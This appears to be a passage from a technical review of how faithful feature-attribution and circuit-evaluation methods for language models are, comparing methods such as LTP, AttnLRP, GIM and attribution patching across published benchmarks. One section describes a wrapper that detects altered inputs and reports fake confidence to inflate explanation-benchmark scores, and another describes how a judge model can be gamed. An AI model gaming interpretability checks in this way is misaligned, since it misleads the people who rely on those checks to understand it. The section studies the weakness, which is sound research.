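BERT and RoBERTa were pretrained with mask tokens. Most current language models weren't, so the usual replacements can be very unusual inputs for them. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) tested this with Gemma-2b, a small model from Google, in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*. They counted an altered text as out of distribution if the model assigned it a lower probability than 99% of the original texts. The table shows the share of altered film-review sentences that were out of distribution by this criterion. The ranges cover three attribution methods, which selected different tokens to replace.

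| Replacement | Instruction-tuned Gemma-2b | Gemma-2b fine-tuned on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-word token | 97–100% | 1–2% |
| Mask token | 93–99% | under 1% |
| Attention mask | 63–81% | under 1% |
| Deletion | 20–81% | under 3% |
| Text from an editor model | 1–11% | 2% or less |

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh conclude that fine-tuned models are resilient to altered text. But their explanation supports a less favorable reading, that fine-tuning erodes the general knowledge of language a model needs to recognize odd text. If so, the low rates in the last column may just mean that the check has stopped working.

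The editor in the last row is a second language model, trained to fill blanks so that the text fits a given label. The test masks the 10% of tokens that an attribution method ranks highest, and the editor fills the blanks to push the prediction towards the model's second choice. If the prediction doesn't flip, the test masks another 10%, up to half the text. A faithful method should need fewer changes. On the fine-tuned model, with one of the editors, ranking by gradient size needed 33.5% of the tokens on average and random ranking 44.6%. On the instruction-tuned model the gap was much smaller, 41.4% against 44.8%.

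For the instruction-tuned model, the rankings of attribution methods were similar across three different editors but differed across the other replacements. This is some evidence that the editors give reliable rankings, though they all had the same kind of training and could share a bias.

However, editing a word differs from removing it. In "I watched this film on Tuesday", "watched" probably contributes nothing to a sentiment prediction, but changing it to "hated" flips the prediction. The test therefore rewards a method for finding words whose replacement would change the prediction, and these may not be the words that mattered to the original prediction. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also warn that the editor may learn to exploit the model's shortcuts.

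A recent method for images tries to prevent the filling from adding evidence. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness Under the Distribution*, start from the problem that black pixels aren't neutral. If a classifier separates black cats from white cats, painting part of a black cat black doesn't remove the evidence and may even strengthen it. Their test, FUD, keeps the top-ranked pixels fixed, fills the rest with noise and uses a diffusion model, which turns noise into realistic images, to complete the picture. After the first few steps, the filled pixels move in the direction

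$$\nabla \log P(x_t) - \nabla \log P(y \mid x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the partly completed image and $y$ is the class that the classifier originally predicted. The first term makes the image more realistic, and the second pushes it away from evidence for $y$.

A program that detects unusual inputs is worse at telling altered images from real ones when FUD is used instead of ordinary deletion. It scored 0.69 with FUD and 0.90 with ordinary deletion, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Confidence also falls more steadily as FUD removes more of the image, which Zhu and colleagues regard as a sign of reliability.

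I doubt that last step would persuade a sceptic.

The second term always pushes the filling away from the predicted class, and it can push further when the gap is larger, so confidence might fall steadily even under a poor ranking. The filling can also supply evidence against the class, so it isn't neutral. Zhu and colleagues keep only the important pixels and never only the unimportant ones, partly because keeping only the unimportant ones could let the second term produce adversarial images that destabilise the score. FUD also needs a diffusion model trained on suitable images, and it takes a few seconds per image, whereas painting pixels black is almost instant.

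### Inflating the scores

If a model can respond to altered inputs in ways unrelated to its normal behaviour, someone can exploit this on purpose. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, built a wrapper that does so. They trained a detector to distinguish three kinds of input: an original text, the top-ranked tokens alone, and a text with those tokens missing. The wrapper then acts on the result:

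- It passes an original text to the model as usual, so predictions don't change.
- Given only the top-ranked tokens, it reports 100% confidence in the predicted label, which gives the best possible sufficiency.
- Given a text without those tokens, it reports 0% confidence in that label, which gives the best possible comprehensiveness.

Suppose the model is 70% confident that a review is positive, and 40% confident when the top-ranked words are removed. Comprehensiveness is the difference, 0.30. With the wrapper, the model's confidence without those words drops to zero, so comprehensiveness rises to 0.70, even though the prediction and the highlighted words don't change.

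On film reviews, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of attention weights from 0.18 to 0.89. Even random highlights scored 0.65 with the wrapper, while LIME, the best of the real methods, scored 0.38 without it. The scores would have been higher still if the detector had been perfect.

Nobody is likely to build such a wrapper by accident, and it needs a new detector for each pair of model and attribution method. It mainly threatens contests between models and training that optimises these scores directly. But it also shows that a high score may be no evidence of how a model handles ordinary text.

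Using a separate model as the judge doesn't solve the problem. EVAL-X trains a second model on randomly masked texts and checks whether it can recover the right label from the highlighted tokens. Hsia and colleagues got high scores on EVAL-X by highlighting the words in each text most typical of the predicted label in the training data, using nothing from the original model except its prediction. With 10 highlighted tokens the judge was 84% accurate, and with 100 it matched the original model's accuracy of 92%.

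### How circuit scores move

Researchers usually test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the full model's logit difference survives. Wang and colleagues reported 87% for their IOI circuit. They replaced whole heads with averages, separately for each token position. Miller and colleagues varied these choices while keeping the circuit the same, and got scores ranging from below 0% to above 100%.

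Replacing activations with counterfactual ones gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, and ablating at every position gave lower scores than taking account of the positions specified in the circuit. Ablating edges instead of whole heads gave much higher scores. The version with edges and specific positions best matches the circuit that Wang and colleagues described. Its median score was well over 100%, meaning the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does.

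The faithfulness score also depends on the order of averaging and dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Averaging across prompts first and then dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 80%. Dividing on each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues found that dividing first raised the score substantially, and that a few individual prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. An average near 100% can therefore include many prompts on which the circuit behaves quite differently from the model.

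The replacement can also determine which circuit counts as correct. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Replacing its activation with a counterfactual one preserves that information, so the edge looks unnecessary, but replacing it with zero removes the information and breaks the program. Earlier work had used zeros to define the correct circuit, then penalized three search methods that used counterfactual activations for missing such edges. When Miller and colleagues also used counterfactual activations to define the correct circuit, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

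### When a method and its test use the same replacement

A method has an advantage if it computes its scores with the same replacement as the test. Take the component from the start of this section, which writes 6 on the prompt, 5 on average and 4 on the counterfactual. Suppose a second component writes 6 on the prompt, 3 on average and 6 on the counterfactual. Measured against the average, the first component scores 1 and the second scores 3. Measured against the counterfactual, the first scores 2 and the second scores 0. If the test uses counterfactual activations, a method that uses averages will waste space in its circuit on the second component.

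In MIB, Mueller and colleagues compared three replacements directly by running EAP with each, then testing all the resulting circuits with counterfactual activations. The first three columns of results give CMD, the gap between the circuit's behaviour and the full model's, where lower is better. The last column gives the probability, in a model with a known circuit, that an edge in the circuit outscores one outside it.

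| Replacement used to find the circuit | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | MCQA, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Mean | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Optimal | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual activations beat averages on all 11 combinations of model and task that used CMD. Mueller and colleagues expected this, because the search then resembles the test more closely and picks out the distinction that the prompt pairs contain. On the known circuit, where the score doesn't depend on ablation, counterfactual activations came last. These differences are small and come from a single model, but they suggest that at least part of the advantage on CMD comes from the search's similarity to the test.

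Using the same replacement in the search and the test is a problem when the result is supposed to show that one method is more faithful in general. Someone who only wants to know what distinguishes two particular prompts should use those prompts for both. Hase and colleagues reduced the advantage of matching the test in their comparison by giving LIME and most of the other methods the test's attention-mask replacement. Even so, trying random sets of tokens and keeping whichever scored best beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, because that search optimised the test score directly.

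## How the methods compare on token-removal tests

Most comparisons of attribution methods are run by people introducing a new one, and the new method tends to rank at or near the top. All six comparisons in the table below fit this pattern. This doesn't make the results wrong, but each comparison includes only the methods that the people running it chose to test.

| Run by | Their own method | Tested on | No results for |
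|---|---|---|---|
| Jantsch and colleagues | LTP | 6 models, up to 3 datasets each | perturbation methods, AttnLRP, GIM |
| Edin and colleagues | GIM | 7 models, 6 datasets | perturbation methods, attention weights, DePass |
| Hong and colleagues | DePass | 6 models, 2 datasets | perturbation methods, LRP |
| Ghasemi Madani and colleagues | Noiser | 6 models, 3 datasets | LRP and other decomposition methods |
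| Shilpika and colleagues | probabilistic attribution | 6 models, 7 prompts | IG, decomposition methods |
| Monteiro Paes and colleagues | MExGen, which scores sentences before words | summaries and question answering | gradient and decomposition methods |

None of the six tests a perturbation method against AttnLRP, GIM or LTP.

### Attention weights against IG, DePass and LTP

Jantsch and colleagues ran their main experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They replaced token embeddings with zeros in the order each method ranked them and measured how much of the right answer's probability remained. They zeroed tokens anywhere in the prompt on Known 1000, but only in the passage on SQuAD v2.0 and only in the review on IMDb. The table gives each method's total score from a single run, calculated as recovery minus disruption, so higher is better.

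| Method | Known 1000 | SQuAD v2.0 | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Attention, last layer | 19.57 | 60.08 | 11.89 |
| Attention, mean | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Input times gradient | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| IG | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Information Flow Routes | −4.27 | 12.35 | −0.51 |
| DePass | 16.28 | 59.16 | −15.84 |
| LTP | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

LTP ranks first on all three datasets and, surprisingly, plain attention weights rank second on all three. They beat both IG and DePass on Known 1000 and SQuAD, although on SQuAD only the mean weights do so, because the last layer alone does slightly worse than IG.

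Random scores get 8.56 on Known 1000, so methods should be compared with that baseline rather than with zero. Input times gradient is no better than chance on this dataset, and IG is only six points above it. The baseline is probably this high because the recovery test ends with the full prompt and the disruption test ends with an empty one. In a prompt of ten tokens, that last step makes up a tenth of the score. On longer texts it contributes little, and random scores get close to zero.

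Most of LTP's lead comes from recovery. On disruption alone, where lower is better, last-layer attention narrowly beats LTP on Known 1000 (5.26 against 5.79), as does mean attention on SQuAD (17.06 against 17.73). Attention weights therefore work at least as well as LTP on these two datasets if the only goal is to find the tokens whose removal breaks the answer.

Information Flow Routes does worse than random scores on two of the three. This is less surprising given that its scores don't depend on which output token the user wants to explain.

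Jantsch and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment on five other models and say the results reproduce the same ordering, which slightly overstates the agreement. LTP scores highest in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. Mean attention beats it on IMDb with Llama-2-7B-Chat, by 31.85 to 26.32, and DePass beats it on Known 1000 with Qwen3-4B, by 20.50 to 15.83. The better of the two attention scores beats both IG and DePass in nine of the 12 combinations, and the three exceptions are all on Known 1000. With Mistral-7B, for example, IG scores 28.42, DePass 27.89 and attention 23.66.

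The most important method missing from the experiment is AttnLRP, which should give nearly the same token scores as LTP at its default setting. The results are good evidence that splitting credit evenly between content and control works better than IG, but they can't show that LTP improves on AttnLRP.

### AttnLRP and GIM against the older gradient methods

Edin and colleagues did include AttnLRP. They used seven instruction-tuned models with between 1 and 9 billion parameters and six datasets of yes-or-no questions, BoolQ and five others:

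- FEVER and SciFact ask whether a document supports a claim.
- HateXplain asks whether a post contains hate speech.
- Two sentiment datasets consist of film reviews and Twitter posts.

The test replaces each removed token's embedding with that of a whitespace token. The older methods are input times gradient, integrated gradients (IG) and DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its value on a reference input and assigns credit according to the difference.

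AttnLRP had no implementation for the two Gemma models, so the averages below cover only the three Llama and two Qwen models on which all five methods ran. The averages are calculated from the published scores.

| Dataset (average tokens) | Input times gradient | IG | DeepLIFT | AttnLRP | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter (78) | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| HateXplain (314) | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
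| FEVER (336) | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| SciFact (448) | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Film reviews (930) | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| BoolQ (1,184) | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Comprehensiveness, all six (higher is better) | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Sufficiency, all six (lower is better) | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.36 |

AttnLRP and GIM score much better than the older methods and very close to each other. Their comprehensiveness differs by 0.05 or less in 27 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset. GIM has a clearer advantage on sufficiency, where it does better in 21 combinations and AttnLRP does better in five. Some of that advantage may come from the baseline. GIM measures each embedding relative to the whitespace token, which the test also substitutes for removed tokens, while AttnLRP normally measures from zero.

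GIM and AttnLRP both freeze the normalisation factor and halve the gradient at products, and these steps seem to contribute most to their performance. For Llama-3.2 1B on BoolQ, GIM's comprehensiveness is 0.69. It falls to 0.36 without the frozen normalisation and to 0.45 without the halving, but only to 0.68 without the higher softmax temperature, which AttnLRP lacks. The effect of each change also depends on the others. On HateXplain with the same model, adding any one of GIM's three changes to input times gradient lowered comprehensiveness from 0.53 to about 0.40, but adding all three raised it to 0.68.

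There are exceptions to the general ranking, most of them small:

- IG has the best comprehensiveness for Gemma-2 2B on FEVER (0.47, against 0.42 for GIM), SciFact (0.58 against 0.57) and Twitter (0.53 against 0.52).
- DeepLIFT has the best comprehensiveness for Qwen-2.5 3B on Twitter, at 0.75. GIM gets 0.72 and AttnLRP 0.66.
- IG has the best sufficiency for Llama-3.2 3B on Twitter, at 0.59. AttnLRP and GIM both get 0.61.
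- AttnLRP has worse sufficiency than input times gradient for Qwen-2.5 3B on HateXplain, 0.71 against 0.63.

Qwen-2.5 1.5B accounts for much of IG's poor average. IG's comprehensiveness on this model is 0.03 or lower on five of the six datasets, so removing IG's top-ranked tokens hardly lowered the output. Without this model, IG would average 0.48, slightly above input times gradient at 0.45 but well below AttnLRP at 0.68.

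Llama-3.2 1B always answers "positive" on the two sentiment datasets. Edin and colleagues don't consider this a problem, since they want to explain what a model does whether or not it does the task well. That's fair, but on those datasets the test measures the model's confidence in an answer it gives for every input.

The older methods fall further behind as texts get longer. The best of them trails AttnLRP by 0.12 on Twitter posts, by about 0.2 on HateXplain and FEVER, and by nearly 0.3 on film reviews and BoolQ. Length is a plausible cause because, if a method's scores are noisy, an irrelevant token is more likely to score highest by chance in a text that has 1,000 of them. But the six datasets also differ in many other ways, so they can't establish that length is the cause.

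The comparison includes no random scores, so we can't tell which of the weaker results are worse than chance. Edin and colleagues list Ali and colleagues' version of LRP, which freezes the attention weights, as a baseline, but their results table has no row for it. That result would have been useful because You and colleagues found that freezing the weights agreed better with occlusion than AttnLRP did.

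### DePass on short prompts

Hong and colleagues tested DePass on Known 1000 and IOI, mainly with Llama-2-13B-Chat. They compared it with input times gradient, IG, Gradient SHAP and three kinds of attention score. Removing the top-ranked tokens from DePass lowered the answer's probability substantially more than removing the top-ranked tokens from the other methods. But keeping only the top-ranked tokens gave similar results for every method, with attention slightly ahead.

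The methods may look alike on the sufficiency test because they all do badly. In Hong and colleagues' results for Llama-2-7B-Chat on Known 1000, keeping the half of the tokens that DePass ranked highest changed the probability by 82% on average, and keeping 90% of them changed it by 44%. A prompt such as "Audible.com is owned by" has so few tokens that losing almost any of them can ruin it. Hong and colleagues suggest instead that most methods pass the test because they find the key tokens.

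The LTP experiment supports this reading. On Known 1000, random scores have a recovery of 22.78, and attention, IG and DePass all fall between 24 and 26. Only LTP, at 33.88, is well above the random baseline. The measure does separate the methods on SQuAD, where the question stays intact and recovery ranges from 47 for the plain gradient to 93 for LTP.

The two groups also disagree about the same model on the same dataset, Llama-2-7B-Chat on Known 1000. Hong and colleagues found that removing DePass's top tokens caused a sharper fall than removing those chosen by attention. Jantsch and colleagues found that attention did better, with disruption scores of 5.97 for mean attention and 7.55 for DePass (lower is better). The results may differ because Hong and colleagues built a new prompt from the remaining tokens, whereas Jantsch and colleagues kept every position and set the removed tokens'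 embeddings to zero. The two groups may also have used different subsets of the prompts.

### One decisive span or many small clues

Methods can rank differently on Known 1000 and SQuAD, where one short span usually decides the answer, than on IMDb, where the evidence is spread out. A linear model with four tokens shows why. Suppose one token contributes 3 to the output and the others contribute nothing. Any method that ranks that token first gets the best possible comprehensiveness, however it orders the rest.

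Now suppose the four tokens contribute 3, 1, 1 and −2. Removing them in that order lowers the output by a total of 3, 4, 5 and then 3, for an average of 3.75. A method that ranks tokens by the size of their effect but ignores its direction would remove the −2 token second. The total drops would then be 3, 1, 2 and 3, for an average of 2.25. When evidence is spread out, a method has to get many small contributions right, including their signs.

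Attention weights can do well on SQuAD, probably because the model copies its answer from the passage and has to attend to the place it copies from. But the weights have no signs, so they don't show whether a word supports the answer or counts against it. In a mixed review, the model may attend as strongly to "superb" as to "way too short". Jantsch and colleagues make a similar point about attention and sentiment.

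Whether scores are signed can't be the whole explanation, because IG has signed scores and does no better than attention on IMDb. IG may be too noisy to rank dozens of small contributions.

Scale also explains part of the apparent drop on IMDb. With random removal, the average disruption score is 84 on IMDb and 51 on SQuAD, so the model stays confident about a review even when many of its words are gone, which leaves less room for a good ranking to stand out. The fall in mean attention's total from 72.40 to 11.53 therefore exaggerates how much worse mean attention performs on IMDb.

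DePass's recovery on IMDb is 69.65, compared with 85.93 for random scores, so the tokens it ranks highest support the answer less well than randomly chosen tokens. It also does badly on IMDb with Llama-2-7B-Chat, where its total is −12.06.

Jantsch and colleagues attribute LTP's success on IMDb to its use of both content and control pathways, but their own sensitivity tests only partly support this. When they varied the balance between the two pathways on IMDb, the total was 38.26 with equal weights, 27.44 with content alone and 6.54 with control alone. Including control helps, but content alone reaches more than 70% of the equal-weight score, even with the attention weights frozen. The same equal-weight setting scored 30.17 in the main comparison, and they don't explain the difference, so it is safer to compare the sensitivity figures only with one another.

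DePass freezes the attention weights too. The obvious remaining difference is in the MLP blocks, where DePass's softmax gives even opposing tokens a positive share. On a text full of conflicting clues, that could easily rank the wrong tokens near the top. Hong and colleagues compared the softmax with linear sharing on Known 1000, and the softmax did clearly better. Removing the top 10% of tokens changed the probability by 81% with the softmax and 59% with linear sharing. But Known 1000 prompts are short and their evidence is concentrated. Repeating the comparison on IMDb would show whether the softmax is the cause.

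### Where perturbation methods fit in

Edin and colleagues left out perturbation methods because of the compute they require. BoolQ prompts average 1,184 tokens, so occlusion would need over 1,000 model runs per prompt. Comparisons that include perturbation methods use smaller models, fewer prompts or weaker competing methods.

The largest of these is by Ghasemi Madani and colleagues, who tested Noiser against nine older methods on six models with between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters. Besides Known 1000, they used two other datasets:

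- LongRA contains pairs of related words, such as "Japan" and "Tokyo", separated by an irrelevant sentence. The model has to produce the second word.
- WikiBio supplies the opening of a Wikipedia biography, and the model continues it for ten tokens.

The table gives some of the averages over the six models. Each value is the logarithm of the ratio of the method's faithfulness to that of random scores, so a negative value is worse than random.

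| Method | Known 1000 | LongRA | WikiBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, last layer | −0.04 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Input times gradient | 0.59 | 2.40 | 2.04 |
| IG | 0.48 | 2.25 | 1.78 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.52 | 2.58 | 1.89 |
| LIME | 0.44 | 0.48 | 1.54 |
| Occlusion | 0.46 | 3.01 | 3.67 |
| Noiser | 1.81 | 5.07 | 5.58 |

Noiser has the highest average score on every dataset by a wide margin. Among the older methods, occlusion is the best on LongRA and WikiBio but middling on Known 1000. LIME also removes tokens but mostly scores poorly, so perturbation methods do not always do well on these tests.

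These figures should be read with some caution because they come from the uncorrected soft metrics, which favour methods with high scores overall. This could explain why attention is slightly worse than random here on Known 1000 but second only to LTP in the experiment by Jantsch and colleagues. The attention weights on a prompt sum to 1, so most of them are small. Unless they are rescaled, the soft sufficiency test will erase nearly the whole prompt, even if the ranking is good. A test that uses only the ranking doesn't have this problem.

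There also seems to be an error in the LongRA results. Eight of the nine older methods have the same score to four decimal places for Gemma-2 2B and Gemma-2 9B. Scores for two different models are unlikely to match that closely, so someone may have copied one column into the other. Without the two Gemma models, occlusion still leads the older methods on LongRA with an average of 2.79, but IG moves up from fourth to second with 2.73, ahead of DeepLIFT at 2.49.

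Shilpika and colleagues compared their probabilistic score with input times gradient, Gradient SHAP, LIME, occlusion and ReAgent, a method that replaces tokens with plausible alternatives. They used comprehensiveness, sufficiency, a deletion curve and infidelity, which is the squared difference between the change that the scores predict and the change that random perturbations cause. They report that their method does better than the others or comes close in most cases. However, they tested it on only seven prompts and six models, all with fewer than 2 billion parameters. A single unusual prompt, such as the one that asks what year Albert Einstein visited Mars, could change the order of the methods, so the results show that the method works more than they establish a ranking.

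Monteiro Paes and colleagues looked at longer outputs (summaries and answers to questions about a document). They tested three versions of MExGen, based on occlusion, LIME and L-SHAP, and found that MExGen can give more faithful explanations than the available alternatives. One alternative was to ask a language model to rank the parts of the document that mattered most to its answer, and MExGen did better even when that model was as strong as DeepSeek-V3. People who judged the explanations rated some methods as more faithful than others that had scored about equally on the automated tests, but these ratings are better evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness.

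These results are not a reliable way to compare occlusion with AttnLRP. Occlusion often beats IG, and AttnLRP beats IG by a lot, but the two findings come from different metrics, token replacements, models and datasets. The ranking of attention on Known 1000 shows how much such differences can matter.

Occlusion would be easy to test directly on Known 1000, where the prompts are so short that it needs only about ten runs for each. I expect it to do well on disruption. If occlusion uses the same replacement and the same output as the test, it ranks first the token whose removal does the most damage, so no other method can beat it at the first step. Recovery is harder to predict because it depends on the combined effect of the top-ranked tokens when the others are removed, which occlusion doesn't measure.

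## Checking component scores against activation patching

Methods such as attribution patching estimate the effect of patching each component, so a tester can check their scores one at a time. The tester patches each component, records how much the output changes, and compares that change with the estimate. This takes a model run for every component on every prompt, so most such checks cover attention heads or a limited set of neurons. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations that one could patch on a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model.

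### What counts as agreement

Suppose exact patching measures the effects of five heads as 4, 2, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, and a method that uses less compute estimates them as 8, 4, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06. Whether these estimates are good depends on the measure used to compare them with the exact effects.

| Measure | What it compares | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | whether the estimates rise in proportion to the exact effects | above 0.99 |
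| Spearman rank correlation | the order of all five heads | 0.60 |
| Top-2 overlap | how many of the two most important heads the method also ranks in its top two | 100% |
| Relative error on the top two | the average error on those heads, divided by the range of the exact effects | 75% |

Pearson correlation depends mostly on the largest effects and isn't affected by scale, so it doesn't show that the estimates are twice as large as they should be. Spearman correlation weights every head equally, so the three heads that barely matter lower it. Published tests use the same measures with the top five, ten or twenty components.

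All four measures use the effect of patching one component alone as the ground truth. If two heads are redundant, patching either one alone has no effect, so a method has to score both at zero to match the patching results.

### Early results for attribution patching

Syed and colleagues compared EAP's scores with exact effects on a task where a small model completes the documentation of a Python function. The R-squared was 0.27 (a correlation of about 0.52). The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, which they took to mean that EAP overestimates the importance of edges by about a factor of two.

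The slope is weak evidence for that. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two spreads. Here that ratio is about 1 (0.531 / 0.52), so the estimates and the exact effects vary by about the same amount, and noise alone would produce a slope near a half. They have better evidence from the outliers. When they gradually changed the worst-estimated edge from its original activation to its counterfactual one, the output changed steeply at first and then flattened, so a straight line drawn from the start overshot. The other outliers behaved the same way.

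Kramár and colleagues looked for components that matter but get a low score, and found two reasons this happens. One is saturated attention, where the gradient is close to zero even though a full patch would move the head's attention elsewhere. The other is cancellation between a component's direct effect and its effect through later layers. If a component raises the output by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, its total effect is 0.10. Overestimating the indirect effect by 10% makes the total 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

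Their improved version, AtP\*, recomputes the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key and uses the gradient only for the computation after that. To reduce cancellations, it also repeats the backward pass once per layer with that layer's gradient set to zero, then averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Both changes reduced the number of missed components in Pythia-12B. Kramár and colleagues still use the estimates only to decide which components to patch exactly first. An overestimate therefore leads to one unnecessary model run, while an underestimate can mean that a component is never checked.

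### RelP on three kinds of activation

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested whether RelP, which replaces attribution patching's gradient with LRP coefficients, comes closer than attribution patching to the exact effects from activation patching. They measured each method's Pearson correlation with activation patching in eight models, using 100 pairs of IOI prompts in which the two names trade places. In each cell below, the first number is for attribution patching and the second for RelP.

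| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 → 0.992 | 0.979 → 0.962 | 0.753 → 0.968 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.551 → 0.993 | 0.961 → 0.982 | 0.671 → 0.884 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.006 → 0.956 | 0.461 → 0.965 | 0.740 → 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 → 0.967 | 0.981 → 0.986 | 0.728 → 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 → 0.948 | 0.879 → 0.903 | 0.695 → 0.874 |
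| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 → 0.981 | 0.933 → 0.965 | 0.684 → 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 → 0.622 | 0.395 → 0.569 | 0.230 → 0.549 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 → 0.952 | 0.942 → 0.956 | 0.391 → 0.769 |

RelP outperforms attribution patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The most striking difference is on the MLP outputs of GPT-2 large, where the Pearson correlation with activation patching rises from 0.006 to 0.956. Attribution patching may not have misjudged every MLP block in that model, because Pearson correlation gives large values so much weight that one very inaccurate block could ruin the score. The first MLP block in GPT-2 models is known to be difficult, since it acts almost as a second embedding layer and linear approximations to it are unstable.

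RelP's gains over attribution patching on attention outputs are small. In six of the eight models, attribution patching already reaches 0.88 or more, and RelP adds at most about 0.03. On GPT-2 small, RelP does slightly worse. This version of RelP handles the attention softmax the same way attribution patching does.

Qwen2-7B is the only model in the table with more than 3 billion parameters, and RelP's correlations on it are only 0.55 to 0.62. Even at 0.62, the estimates account for less than 40% of the variation in the exact effects. Results from one model aren't enough to establish that size is the cause, but they are a poor sign for using these estimates unchecked on larger models.

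### Why LTP has three different correlations

Jantsch and colleagues scored all 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 200 IOI prompts, once with LTP and once with exact activation patching. The two sets of scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.80 and shared 14 of their top 20 heads. The Spearman correlation was only 0.39 over all heads, but 0.905 among those with a real effect.

About 900 of the 1,024 heads have almost no effect on this task, so their order is close to arbitrary and no low-compute method could be expected to reproduce it. But the 0.905 still makes LTP look better than it is, because identifying the smaller group requires running activation patching, and leaving out the other 900 heads also leaves out any that LTP wrongly ranked near the top. The top-20 overlap includes those mistakes and is probably the most useful of the four figures. LTP also doesn't use the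 counterfactual prompt, so its scores can't reflect which part of a head's output the swap would change.

Plain attribution patching may do about as well over the full ranking. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports a Kendall rank correlation of 0.41 for it on the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, also on IOI. Kendall values are usually lower than Spearman values on the same data. The two experiments also differ in prompts, output measures and model versions, so this is only a rough comparison.

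Agreement can be much worse on other kinds of model. For reward models, which rate the quality of a response, *reward-lens* (2026) compares each component's direct contribution to the rating with its patching effect. None of the six rank correlations was above 0.3, and three were negative. In one case the last MLP blocks had the largest direct contributions and almost no patching effect, while the first two blocks had the largest patching effects. Each correlation comes from a single pair of responses, but the pattern is what one would expect of scores that omit indirect effects.

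Attribution patching does count those indirect effects, but its accuracy also varies between models, so a good result on one model is weak evidence that it will be accurate on another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports a correlation between attribution patching and activation patching of 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 in π0.5, both of which are models that control robots.

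### Adding the second-order term

Zhang and Wang set out to predict where attribution patching will fail and to correct it there. Let $\delta = a' - a$ be the difference between a component's counterfactual and original activations. The exact change in the metric is

$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) = \nabla M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \Phi(\delta)$$

The first term is the attribution patching estimate, written here as a change instead of a fall. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and its term measures how much the slope changes along the patch. $\Phi$ is the remainder, which shrinks with the cube of the patch's size if the function is smooth enough.

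The correction adds the second-order term, which doesn't require computing the full Hessian $H$. A program computes the gradient, takes its dot product with $\delta$ and differentiates the result again to get the Hessian-vector product (HVP) $H\delta$. In the earlier query-and-key example, where the product is $20X^2$ and $X$ moves from 3 to 1, the gradient gives an estimated fall of 240, but the actual fall is 160. Adding the second-order term, $\tfrac12 \times 40 \times (-2)^2 = 80$, reduces the estimated fall to exactly 160, and the correction is exact for any other quadratic function too.

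The relevant curvature is that of the whole network after the patch. Zhang and Wang found that it was 2 to 66 times larger than the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting with the neuron's own curvature gave errors above 750%, much larger than the errors without any correction.

A large patch can still defeat the correction. Take $y = 1 - e^{-x}$ and move $x$ from 0 to 4. The output rises by 0.98. The gradient predicts 4, and the second-order estimate is $4 - 8 = -4$, which has the wrong sign. The curve bends sharply at the start and then levels off, but the correction assumes that it goes on bending at the same rate. Splitting the patch into $K$ steps and measuring both terms afresh at the start of each one avoids this:

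$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\nabla M(a_{k-1})\cdot\frac{\delta}{K} + \frac{1}{2K^2}\,\delta^\top H(a_{k-1})\,\delta\right], \qquad a_{k-1} = a + \frac{k-1}{K}\,\delta$$

With five steps, the estimate in this example is 0.86. The bound on the remaining error falls with the square of the number of steps.

The table gives relative errors, in percent, for the five heads with the largest exact effects. The output here is the log probability of the correct token. IG moves one head at a time along its own path in ten steps. Zhang and Wang considered it too slow to run on the largest models.

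| Model and task | Attribution patching | HVP, one step | HVP, five steps | IG | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 | 54.71 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.80 | 5.69 | 2.94 | 3.16 | 24.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | – | 30.56 |
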